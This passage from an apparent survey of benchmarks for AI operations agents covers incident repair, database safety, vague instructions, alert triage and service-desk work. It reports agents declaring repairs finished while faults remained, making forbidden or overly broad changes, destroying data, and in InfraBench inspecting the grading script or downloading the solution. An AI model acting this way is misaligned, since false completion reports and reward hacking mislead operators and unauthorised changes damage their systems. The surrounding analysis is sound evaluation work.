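Of the 672 that failed, 340 failed only the outcome gate. In some of these, the fix had not yet taken effect, such as when a restart was still under way or a queue was still draining. More often, the fault had left damage behind, such as a backlog or duplicate records, and the service could not return to normal until somebody cleared it. Most of these systems stayed out of bounds for the whole 180 seconds. The gate is strict about fixes that are still taking effect, since an engineer might accept a queue that was draining steadily and would be empty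 in ten minutes. In the cases with leftover damage, the agents had declared themselves finished when more work was needed.

Another 329 failed a safety check, and Fu and colleagues do not account for the remaining three. In many of the 329, the agent made the right change and then spoiled it. In 145 runs, the agent moved the database maintenance to a different second that was also unsafe, and in 38 it raised the number of database connections above the permitted maximum after setting it correctly.

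The paper's counts are not fully consistent. Its failure analysis covers 1,948 failed runs, but its pass rates imply 1,861. The paper also reports 340 runs that failed only on outcome, but the table of verdicts above shows 246. The exact split between the two gates is therefore uncertain.

Taking all failed runs together, including those without the full fix, the reasons were:

| What went wrong | Failed runs |
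|---|---|
| A planted fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still out of bounds | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

A run can appear in several rows. The mix of failures also varied by model. The two GPT-6 models ran out of time in more than a quarter of their failures, while Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Terra made forbidden changes in about 30% of theirs.

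#### Partial repairs

On tasks with several faults, agents often stop after finding the first one. In 595 runs, the agent took some but not all of the correct actions. It declared the repair complete in 549 of these runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. An engineer who relied on those declarations would have closed hundreds of incidents with a fault still in the system.

None of the 220 runs without a correct action passed, and runs with part of the fix did little better. This is partly because scoring is all-or-nothing. In the chat task described earlier, removing one of two faults might help users a good deal, but the run would still score zero.

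#### When to stop

Fu and colleagues conclude that agents are held back mainly by not knowing when to stop. They compared what agents did after completing the full fix:

| After the full fix | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made a further change | 931 | 53.0% |
| Declared within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Declared after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

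These correlations do not show that delay causes failure, because the agents chose when to declare. An agent that saw the error rate fall at once had good reason to finish early, and one that still saw errors would have kept looking, so a long delay may be a symptom of a repair that was not working. Hard tasks could also take longer and fail more often, but Fu and colleagues largely rule out this explanation by comparing runs of the same task. Agents that declared within two minutes did better than those that took at least five in 11 of 12 tasks, by 20 points on average. The comparison still cannot show whether a delay caused the failure or resulted from trouble in that run.

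The figures are also hard to reconcile with the 340 runs in which agents declared too soon. If stopping early were the main problem, the quickest agents should have done worst. How long an agent takes probably matters less than what it does in that time. Watching the service under traffic is harmless, but each further change could break something. In the 145 runs with the badly moved maintenance job, the later change directly caused the failed check. To test whether waiting helps, researchers could choose a random half of the runs and make agents in those runs watch the service for five minutes before they declare.

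#### Reasoning effort

The researchers set the level of reasoning effort themselves, so this comparison is a proper experiment. Eight models had the same five levels, with 480 runs at each:

| Effort | Passed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.2% | $1.46 |
| Medium | 40.0% | $1.76 |
| High | 40.2% | $2.23 |
| Extra high | 41.9% | $2.63 |
| Maximum | 43.8% | $3.38 |

From lowest to highest, the pass rate rose by 4.6 points and the cost by a factor of 2.3. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −4.8 to +13.8 points, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a useful one. The pass rate rose by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults but fell by 3.1 points on single-fault tasks.

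If the 4.6-point gain is real, each additional successful repair costs about $42 ($1.92 more per run, divided by 0.046), which is small compared with the cost of a long outage. Uncertainty about whether maximum effort improves results is therefore a stronger argument against using it than the added cost.

#### Limits of the benchmark

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that three runs per setting leave wide margins of error. They also warn that the type of fault, when it appears and the application vary together. All the ERPNext tasks, for instance, have two faults in the live state of a database and queue, so a difference between ERPNext and the chat system could come from either the software or the faults. The agents had no clock, which may explain some of the runs that reached the time limit. Muse Spark's provider also supplied too little capacity, and over a third of the model's failures were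 unfinished runs.

In some of the 448 failures for forbidden changes, the agent may have broken a limit it had no way of knowing about. The agents received only the minimum information needed to solve each task, and the checks were hidden from them. In 51 cases the agent changed protected settings of the PostgreSQL database server, and in 261 it changed something in a different part of the system from the fault. A careful engineer would hesitate over such changes even without a written rule, but could also ask whether they were allowed.

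### Safe repair of databases

A bad database command can delete data that a restart won't restore. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 faults in live PostgreSQL databases with active workloads. A fault can have more than one acceptable repair. An agent gets a "safe pass" if it keeps to the safety rules and either the database measurably recovers or the fault is gone.

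Two specialised database agents, both running on GPT-5.5, and six systems built on general-purpose models attempted every fault. They identified the cause in 32.7% of 848 runs, achieved the required outcome in 19.6% and did so safely in 12.4%, so more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety rule. The best of the eight had a safe pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators.

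Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) note in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that each automated system had one attempt per fault. The best automated result, 17.9%, therefore corresponds to 19 of 106 faults, and the human result to 99. With 106 single attempts, the margin of error on 17.9% is roughly 7 points either way, far too small to explain the 75-point gap.

The meaning of the gap is less clear because the DBA-Bench abstract does not report how many administrators took part, how much time they had, which tools they used or whether they already knew these databases. A specialist with an afternoon for each fault would be a much stronger comparison than an on-call engineer. The human figure does show that the faults can be repaired within the safety rules, which makes it a useful check on the benchmark, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent compares with a particular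 company's staff.

Newer models may do better. In November 2026, *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 454 database faults, and the best, running on GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24. The score combines the speed of the database's workload after the repair with a model judge's marks for the written report, including one for operational safety. An agent could earn part of the score without a complete or safe repair, so it can't be compared with the 17.9%. The researchers also picked cases that a reference agent had found difficult. DBA-Bench appears to have grown, since *DiagDBench* describes it as having 241 cases on two database systems.

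How much harm an unsafe action does depends partly on things outside the agent. Kaya and colleagues gave six small open-weight models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. With default settings, agents permanently destroyed protected rows in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, but in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra. Agents made destructive mistakes on Cassandra too, but it saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, so the researchers could undo them. (The MySQL figure may overstate the risk on a real server, because the test set-up had removed a change log that might have rebuilt the data. In more than half of the loss trials across all nine systems, the agent destroyed only a backup copy.)

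In a separate experiment without any model, the researchers ran a fixed list of mistakes on four relational databases. The minimum backup procedure that each vendor recommends recovered every lost row. Narrower permissions helped less consistently: they stopped agents from deleting whole tables, but on PostgreSQL and MySQL they hardly changed the loss of original rows, because an agent allowed to edit rows can usually delete them too. A mistake that one company fixes in ten minutes might therefore destroy another's customer records. A benchmark's safety score is of little use in predicting the damage unless the company's backups and permissions resemble those in the test.

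### Limits that nobody wrote down

Repair benchmarks give agents a definite goal, but requests at work are often vaguer, such as "delete the old branch" when three branches are old. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such requests, using 69 routine tasks, such as restarting a service, silencing an alert or rolling back a release, with 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The system and the correct action stay the same across versions, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

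The abstract reports that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Agents often asked a question or stopped instead, and the rate over all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. Codex with a small OpenAI model, for example, acted in 48.1% of all runs and crossed a boundary in 32.6%, so it crossed a boundary in 67.8% (32.6/48.1) of the runs in which it acted. The lower range is the better guide to how often a vague request leads to a wrong action, and the higher range is the better guide to how far an operator should trust an action taken after such a request.

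"Crossing a boundary" means changing the wrong object or making a broader change than necessary. The instruction often did not state the boundary, so many of these agents guessed wrong rather than disobeyed. How precisely the instruction named the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of actions were correct and went no further than needed. With the vaguest wording, only 8.6% of actions met that standard, and 75.1% changed the wrong object. When several objects fit the description, the sensible response is to ask which one the user means.

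Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about 40% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% and acted in 83%. How often an agent asked also depended on its harness. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode. But no agent became noticeably more cautious when a mistake would be more serious. On average, agents acted in 65.5% of low-risk cases and 64.0% of high-risk ones.

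Agents did worst on the work closest to incident response. They went too far in 59.8% of runs on deployments and traffic and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% on other kinds of work. Ji and colleagues explain that these tasks go through shared controls, such as routing rules, where one edit can affect many services, while deleting the wrong file affects only that file.

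The study used small models and turned off the confirmation prompts that would let a person stop a bad command. Its simulated systems also held less of the context an operator would use to work out what a colleague meant. Its rates therefore do not predict what would happen at a company that runs a stronger model and approves its actions. But newer models still have the problem. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen 3.7 Max and GPT-5.5 proposed changes outside the intended scope in about 19%, 23% and 45% of 128 operations tasks, respectively. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, none of the agents proposed such changes.

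That sentence came from the answer key, so it correctly identified which components the agent should leave alone. In an outage, the person writing the instruction may not know which component is at fault, so they cannot specify this in advance. A company can still write down what is always off limits, such as the settings of a shared database.

### What happens after the test ends

Three minutes of traffic and a restart will catch many bad repairs, but they can miss a fault that returns slowly or irregularly. If a botched repair fails again at random, once an hour on average, the chance of seeing this within 180 seconds is 1 − e^(−3/60), or about 5%. Incident-Arena makes detection more likely by deliberately setting off the trigger, which works when the researchers know what the trigger is. A much longer test would be needed to catch a memory leak that takes two days to fill a machine, or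 a limit reached only during the Monday morning peak.

Other people's later work can also undo a repair. Many companies keep their Kubernetes manifests in a shared repository and deploy from it. If an agent corrects a setting on the running system but not in the repository, the repair may survive restarts until the next release overwrites it weeks later.

An agent may restore a service without finishing the job. In an *InfraBench* (2026) task that reproduces an outage at a university computing centre, some agents restored the data transfers but left the incident marked as open, and others fixed the original fault but cut off a neighbouring server. That server's operators would be the first to notice, and in a real company they would have a say in the repair.

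The tests described here give the agent no colleagues to consult. An engineer who found that database maintenance was stalling a chat service would probably ask the database team before rescheduling it, because that team may have chosen the time for a reason. In Incident-Arena, an agent that stopped to ask would get no reply and fail the task.

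## Alert triage and continuous operation

Most of the tests described so far begin by telling the agent that something is wrong. The agent handles one incident, and nothing else important breaks while it works. This leaves out much of an on-call engineer's job: noticing a problem, working out which alerts belong together, deciding what to handle first, and coping with a new failure before the last one is fixed. AIOpsLab includes some healthy systems and SREGym can add noise, but both still give the agent one problem at a time.

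An agent's ability to notice incidents matters because monitoring misses many of them. *How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh et al., 2022) examines severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. According to Satarin's (2023) slides on the study, 17% of the 152 incidents lacked either a monitor or adequate telemetry. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues examined 156 severe incidents on a platform that runs language models and found that automatic monitoring detected 74% of them. A benchmark that always starts with an alert leaves out incidents like the remaining 26%.

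### Sending an incident to the right team

In a large company, triage often starts with choosing the team that should investigate. A common measure is the misrouting rate, the share of incidents that the first team has to pass on to another. *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) found rates between 4% and 92% across 20 Microsoft services. Misrouting made triage take about ten times as long on average.

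Urgent incidents were misrouted more often than minor ones. Microsoft grades severity from 0, the worst, to 4. Teams reassigned 41% of severity-1 incidents but only 15% of severity-4 ones, though severity 0 was an exception at 1.4%. An overall rate can hide this difference. Suppose a service has 20 severity-1 incidents and 980 severity-4 incidents, misrouted at those rates. A tool that sent every severity-1 incident to the right team would lower the overall misrouting rate by only 0.8 percentage points, from about 15%, which would look trivial.

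The same researchers tried six older methods for assigning software bugs to developers on Microsoft's incidents. The methods found the right team for 32% to 71% of incidents, but for only 17% to 52% of those that people had misrouted, which were the ones engineers most needed help with.

Language models entered this work a few years later. *Large Language Models Can Provide Accurate and Interpretable Incident Triage* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes COMET, a Microsoft system that removes unimportant log lines and has a model extract keywords from the rest. *Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues) presents a more elaborate system that assigns an agent to each candidate team. The agents search their teams' logs, share what they find and vote on which team should take the incident. If no team wins a majority, the system chooses new candidates and tries again, for up to five rounds.

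On three months of past incidents, Triangle chose the right team in 54.7% of cases within one round and 91.7% within five. Without evidence from the logs, the five-round figure was 65.8%. In production, accuracy ranged from 64% to 97% across teams, so here too the average would be a poor guide for a particular team.

How much such a system can help also depends on how well routing already works. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), 90.7% of the incidents that monitors detected reached the right team the first time, partly because the monitors named the failing service in the incident title. An agent could correct at most the remaining 9.3%, and would make routing less accurate if it misrouted more than that.

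### Filtering alerts

Someone has to find an incident among the alerts before it can be routed. For *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected nine days of alerts from four systems at a large internet company. The gaming system produced 2.85 million alerts and had 138 incidents, or about 220 alerts a minute and more than 20,000 per incident. Many of the alerts came from limits set so low that normal fluctuations crossed them, or from routine events such as nightly restarts.

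AlertGuardian filters these alerts with a small statistical model, because a language model would be too slow and expensive at this volume. The developers add an imaginary alert that fires every minute, and the model learns which real alerts behave most like it, since those are probably noise. A language model then uses company documents to summarize the remaining alerts for the engineer.

The developers measure filtering by the reduction ratio:

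reduction = (alerts before filtering − alerts after filtering) / alerts before filtering

AlertGuardian removed between 93.8% and 95.5% of alerts. On the gaming system, this would still leave about 11 alerts a minute, which is why the summary is needed. A filter that deleted everything would score 100%, so this ratio means little without recall, here the share of critical alerts that the filter keeps. Two older filters removed nearly as many of the gaming system's alerts (88% and 91%) but discarded more of the critical ones. The developers identified critical alerts from incident reports, so an early warning of a problem that nobody wrote up would count as noise, and discarding it would not lower recall.

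AlertGuardian also proposes changes to the rules that trigger alerts. Engineers accepted 375 of its 1,174 proposals, or 32%. This low rate is a good reason to keep requiring their approval, since a bad change could silence a useful alert indefinitely.

### When urgent alerts are rare

The clearest measurements of missed alerts come from computer security. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network under attack. For each of 1,247 alerts, an agent had to search the surrounding records and then either dismiss the alert or send it to a human analyst. Only 225 alerts came from the attack. Two of the measures are:

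missed-alert rate = attack alerts dismissed / all attack alerts

analyst load = alerts sent to analysts / all alerts

The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent, all with the model GPT-4.1. They then built their own, AIDA. The published results imply the following figures:

| Method | Accuracy | Attack alerts missed | Analyst load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every alert | 82.0% | 100% | 0% |
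| Best of the five common approaches | 92.6% | 40.4% | 10.8% |
| AIDA | 98.5% | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Perfect triage | 100% | 0% | 18.0% |

An agent can be 93% accurate and still miss two in five attack alerts. The common approaches sent analysts fewer alerts because they dismissed attacks. AIDA sent analysts only slightly more alerts than a perfect system would.

The simplest of the five approaches, a single pass with at most three searches, performed best. In longer investigations, agents often dismissed alerts wrongly because they treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Asking an agent to review its own work made results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

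AIDA separates these jobs. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a decision, a second challenges the decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. AIDA also requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the common approaches did. However, it was tested on the same alerts its designers had studied to find these weaknesses. Two kinds of scanning also produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so AIDA might do less well on other attacks.

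Urgent alerts are also much rarer in most real streams than the 18% in this test. If 100 in 100,000 alerts were urgent and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, it would pass on 97 of the urgent alerts and roughly 1,170 harmless ones. Only about one in 13 of the alerts that reached an analyst would be urgent. Analysts who see that many false alarms may start to ignore alerts.

Published results from companies often omit the missed-alert rate. *Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alerts from Adobe's online shop. The agent named the faulty component for 88.4% of 250 alerts, compared with 82.4% for engineers on earlier, similar alerts, and took 2.3 minutes instead of 18.4. These figures measure the diagnosis of each alert, not how often the agent would overlook the most urgent alert when several arrived together.

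### SRE-Marathon: sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that combines triage with diagnosis and repair. It puts an agent in charge of a live application for about 90 minutes. It injects around 60 faults during the first 60 minutes, at a rate that rises fourfold, and none during the last 30. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the test removes it. On average, about six faults are active at once, and 10 or 11 at the peak.

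Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes, gives it the full alert history and stops it after 110 seconds. The agent can keep notes between runs. It has to sort the alerts into incidents, report a cause for each and attempt repairs. Its tools can restart a service, roll it back to an earlier version, change its configuration or edit its source code. The three applications have 11, 20 and 41 services.

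#### Faults in realistic proportions

The mix of faults follows the Microsoft Teams study by Ghosh and colleagues, adjusted for each application:

| Cause | Share of severe incidents | Example in SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 27.0% | A new price check rejects valid prices below one dollar |
| Failure of a dependency | 16.4% | A service that others call becomes slow or unreachable |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | A processor has no spare capacity |
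| Deployment error | 13.2% | A release refers to a software image by the wrong label |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% | A service calls a port on which nothing is listening |
| Database or network | 10.5% | A network name stops resolving |
| Authentication failure | 4.6% | A program lacks a permission it needs to start |

Many of the code bugs come from faulty updates. The researchers wrote plausible changes that contained a defect but passed the service's automatic tests, then released them in the normal way. An agent can therefore undo the latest release, as engineers often do first. Rollbacks restored service in 22.4% of the Teams incidents, and nearly 80% of the incidents needed no fix to code or configuration. SRE-Marathon gives a rollback the same credit as a code fix.

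These proportions come from one product's severe incidents in 2020 and 2021. Ghosh and colleagues left out about 35% of incidents because the reports on them were incomplete. The mix is better grounded than one researchers made up, but another company's mix could differ considerably.

#### How the score works

SRE-Marathon checks three stages for every fault *f*:

- *a* = 1 if the agent correlated the fault, meaning that it reported an incident containing at least one of the fault's alerts. Each reported incident can count for only one fault, so putting every alert into a single incident earns almost nothing.
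- *b* = 1 if the agent located the fault by naming exactly the right service and the faulty part, such as a configuration setting.
- *c* = 1 if the agent repaired the fault before the test removed it, and the repair lasted.

With *F* faults, the score is

score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/F) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3,

where *d* is 1 if the agent ever attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise. Because of the products *ab* and *abc*, a later stage counts only if the agent has passed the earlier ones.

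Suppose an agent faces 60 faults, correlates 48, locates 30 of those and repairs one of the 30. With no forbidden operation, its score is

100 × (48 + 30 + 1) / (3 × 60) = 43.9.

That would be the highest score so far, although 59 faults remained unrepaired. An agent that correlated every fault and did nothing else would score 33.3. The score measures progress through the stages, so the repair rate is a better guide to whether an agent can keep a service running.

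#### Results

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with two language models each, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, uses no model. It opens an incident for each affected part of the application and looks up the response in a fixed table, such as a rollback for a high error rate. Each row below averages one run on each of the three applications:

| Method and model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Score |
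|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 25.6 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 23.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

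The fixed table repaired 2.4% of the faults, more than any other method. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, and it did so three times, once with Kimi and twice with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Keep-agent's lead probably comes from grouping alerts by simple rules, such as putting alerts about the same service together. It does this with Keep, an open-source alert manager, and a language model then diagnoses each incident and plans the repair. RAG uses the same telemetry and almost the same prompt, but its model also does the grouping. The rules grouped alerts better than either model did. With Kimi, they raised the share of correlated faults from 42.6% to 77.5% and the score from 23.5 to 41.3. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the score rose from 8.2 to 31.3.

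Grouping is partly ambiguous, though, because between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could belong to more than one active fault. An agent may therefore earn some credit for correlating a fault that it did not distinguish from the others.

#### Why so few repairs succeeded

Agents usually acted on a faulty service but chose a remedy that didn't work. With Kimi, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted faults that it never repaired. As faults accumulated, ReAct also went from writing 3.9 reports per invocation to 35.5, without a similar increase in repair attempts.

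Two runs with the same type of fault, a wrong image label, show how little time agents had to make a repair. In one, Keep-agent found the faulty service while four other faults were active and rolled it back three minutes after the fault began. The service recovered before the test removed the fault. In the other, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark blocked. It made the correct rollback two minutes before the test was due to remove the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

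The deadlines account for some of the low repair rate. Methods that correlated many faults typically took about three minutes to detect one, leaving one to nine minutes to diagnose and repair it. Rebuilding and releasing a corrected program can take several minutes by itself. Engineers at the data platform in ITBench's example spent two hours on the repair alone, which would have been too late to receive any credit in SRE-Marathon.

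#### Effect on users

An agent can also make matters worse. SRE-Marathon estimates how many user requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, and divides that by the number in a run where nobody intervened. If 24,000 requests fail or are slow without an agent and 30,000 with one, the result is 125%, meaning the agent left users worse off.

Results ranged from 77.4% to 150.5%. Runbook's result was 111% despite its high score. RAG had the worst result with Kimi but reached 93.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

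These differences are hard to trust because the measure varies even when agents do almost nothing. ORBIT never changed the system, yet its results were 92.8% and 98.6%. OpsMem, a diagnosis method, took only five actions in its three runs with Kimi, and its result was 124.3%. Random variation between runs seems at least as likely an explanation as great damage from those five actions. Several no-action runs of each schedule would show how much of the range is due to chance.

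#### Lighter runs

Tian and colleagues also gave ReAct, running on Kimi, shorter runs with five or ten faults. These faults stayed active until the end of the run, so the agent had more time for each:

| Faults per run | Correlated | Located | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

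The repair rate fell from half to almost zero, while the score fell by only about a third. In the five-fault runs, the agent repaired 15 of 30 faults but located only six, so it made most of its repairs without a correct diagnosis, as also happened with some repairs in SREGym. Ten of the 15 repairs earned no repair credit in the score, although users would have benefited from them.

More simultaneous faults probably make the work harder, but this comparison cannot show by how much. The short runs also differed in how long faults lasted, how often the agent ran, where the test ran and which faults occurred.

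#### What the scores mean for production

SRE-Marathon's fault rate was deliberately extreme. The gaming system in the AlertGuardian study had 138 incidents in nine days, or about one every 94 minutes, and SRE-Marathon's hour of faults was roughly 90 times as busy. The 2.4% repair rate is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform on an ordinary shift. It is more relevant to a major outage, when many things break together and an agent has little time for each.

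Stronger models might also do better. Tian and colleagues chose cheaper ones to keep every run under $8, because a company that processes alerts all day would care about the cost. The 110-second limit also handicaps coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, which had 30 minutes per problem in SREGym and an hour in Incident-Arena. Here they had to interrupt an investigation and resume it at the next invocation.

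The ranking is uncertain too, since each method was tested on only one fault schedule per application. ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on the 20-service shop under three different schedules (the last on a different cluster). Keep-agent's 7.8-point lead over Runbook is smaller than that spread, although using the same schedule for every method makes the comparison fairer.

SRE-Marathon hardly tests how well agents prioritize faults, because it weights every fault equally. An agent that repaired a product recommendation panel while customers could not pay would score as high as one that repaired the checkout first. The count of failed and slow requests would reflect some of the difference, but a failed payment counts the same as a failed recommendation.

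## Routine operations: provisioning, consoles, service desks and networks

Much of operations work consists of routine tasks outside outages, such as creating machines, opening network ports, releasing new versions and answering tickets. *GUIOpsBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from Google's SRE handbook that engineers spend about 33% of their time on repetitive manual work of this kind. These jobs usually have a known goal and often a written procedure, so the agent has less to diagnose. The difficulty is finishing everything the job requires, including parts no user would notice.

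### InfraBench: servers, storage and databases

*InfraBench*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Iowa State University, has 12 tasks that range from restoring power to a physical server to correcting an application's database connections. In one, the agent deploys Ceph, a storage system that spreads data over several machines. Most of the others begin with something broken, such as a crashed database node, a damaged disk array or settings that have drifted from their intended values. None of the 12 is a migration, though the researchers plan to add some.

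Agents have full administrator rights and typically 30 minutes. Depending on the task, they work on physical servers, virtual machines or containers. A program then inspects what they leave behind. The design allows for four kinds of check, although few tasks use them all:

- Immediate: did the agent achieve the objective?
- Live: does the system keep working under load or repeated probes?
- Restart: does the change survive a restart?
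- Teardown: did the agent remove what it should have, including leftover records of the incident?

On most tasks, a check counts for more if the tested agents often failed it:

weight = (1 − share of attempts that passed the check) + 0.1

An agent that passes seven of eight checks but fails the hardest one might score about 0.53 instead of 0.875. The researchers have fixed the weights for future agents, but a different initial group of agents would have produced different scores.

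They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task. Five of them show the range:

| Model and harness | Mean score | Perfect attempts | Tasks perfect at least once | Tasks perfect all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 89.2% | 77.8% | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Grok 4.5, Cursor CLI | 84.3% | 75.0% | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 83.1% | 72.2% | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
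| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 52.6% | 36.1% | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 45.5% | 36.1% | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

(The last column follows from the published scores for each task.)

Fable left something undone in 22% of attempts, about twice the rate that its score of 89.2% might suggest. It completed only two-thirds of the tasks perfectly on every attempt. With 12 tasks, the differences between the top three are too small to rank them.

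#### Work left unfinished

Agents usually got the system working again but often didn't finish the rest of the job. They passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the change would last, and 38.9% on cleanup. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks, so the last figure is weak evidence about cleanup in general. But those two tasks account for six of Fable's eight imperfect attempts.

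One of the two is the outage at a university computing centre mentioned earlier. Engineers had rebuilt a server, and its new identity no longer matched the one on record, which blocked data transfers. The best attempts typically passed 14 of 15 checks but left the incident marked as open. Only one of 54 attempts cleared that marker, so the check strongly affects the results. Eleven of the 18 combinations averaged 0.50 on the task. The agents cannot see the checks, and the paper does not make clear whether the instructions mentioned the marker. If they did not, the agents may have failed the check only because they did not guess a local custom.

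Other failures involved settings that were harder to see. In one Ceph task, agents restored the cluster's visible health but left in place a limit that slowed recovery on one device. In 15 of the 18 combinations, the agent overlooked such hidden settings at least once.

Investigating a problem could also cause damage. In a database recovery task, the data to be recovered is in a write-ahead log, a file of recent changes not yet merged into the main database file. Opening the database can trigger the merge and discard the pages needed for the recovery. A careful engineer would copy the files first, but 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once.

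Some agents also looked for the answers. In a partial review of 16,511 commands, the researchers flagged 27, including 22 attempts to inspect the grading system. One agent ran the grading script and another downloaded the published solution. Nineteen of the 22 attempts occurred in the database recovery task, which the researchers adapted from a public benchmark. They kept the affected scores, so some successes on that task may not reflect skill.

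Models that cost more did not reliably score higher. Fable's 36 attempts cost about $58 in total and Grok's about $15, while Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $194 and averaged 72.1%. One attempt at the computing-centre task took 1,630 steps.

### Cloud consoles operated by mouse

InfraBench agents type commands, but many operators work in a cloud provider's web console. Huang and colleagues examined two months of tickets at a large cloud company and found that staff had completed 89% of them entirely through a graphical interface. They tested seven models on the live consoles of AWS, Google Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Volcengine. Their benchmark has 1,363 tasks, which average about ten steps each. The agent receives a goal and a written procedure, and it succeeds if the cloud resources end up in the required state.

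GPT-5.2, the best model when using only screenshots, succeeded in 13.7% of tasks. The main obstacle was clicking accurately. In a separate test that specified what to click, GPT-5.2 hit the target 19.1% of the time, and no other model exceeded 8%. Clicks often missed small icons by a few pixels, especially in tables with many identical buttons.

The researchers also ran the models in a harness that reads the page's underlying structure and numbers its buttons and fields, so a model can choose an element by number instead of estimating its position. GPT-5.2's success rate rose to 50.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 2.4% to 48.9%. This harness also divides the work among several agents, so not all of the gain comes from easier clicking. Still, Sonnet's original 2.4% is a poor measure of how well it understands cloud administration.

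These were mid-priced models from 2025 or earlier. Huang and colleagues left out the most capable models because they were expensive and took more than 35 seconds per step. Current models may do much better.

### Service desks

Service-desk agents change records in a ticketing system, where a mistake can go unnoticed for weeks. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight areas of office work with 1,150 tasks. One area is IT service management, which includes incident tickets, change requests and user accounts. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells IT service management software.

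Tasks have 5.3 checks on average, and the agent must pass all of them. The checks cover whether it achieved the goal, kept the records consistent, followed company policy and avoided unwanted changes. In one customer-support task, the agent had to attach a help article to a case and email the customer. It labelled the article "resolution", but the policy requires "suggested" for articles found by automated search. It also never sent the email, because it did not trace the customer's address through the linked records.

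Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall success rate, at 37.4%. Gemini 3 Flash did best in IT service management, at 28.5%. Agents did worst on the checks of permissions and procedure. Thirty tasks were deliberately impossible, for example because a policy forbade them, and the best model declined these without leaving side effects only 53.9% of the time. The researchers had tried draft tasks on leading models and discarded the easy ones, so these rates probably understate agents' success on a typical day's tickets.

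#### Planning or plumbing

Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the agents' main weakness. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a human-written plan raised its success rate in IT service management from 17.6% to 33.3%, while adding irrelevant tools hardly affected its results across the benchmark.

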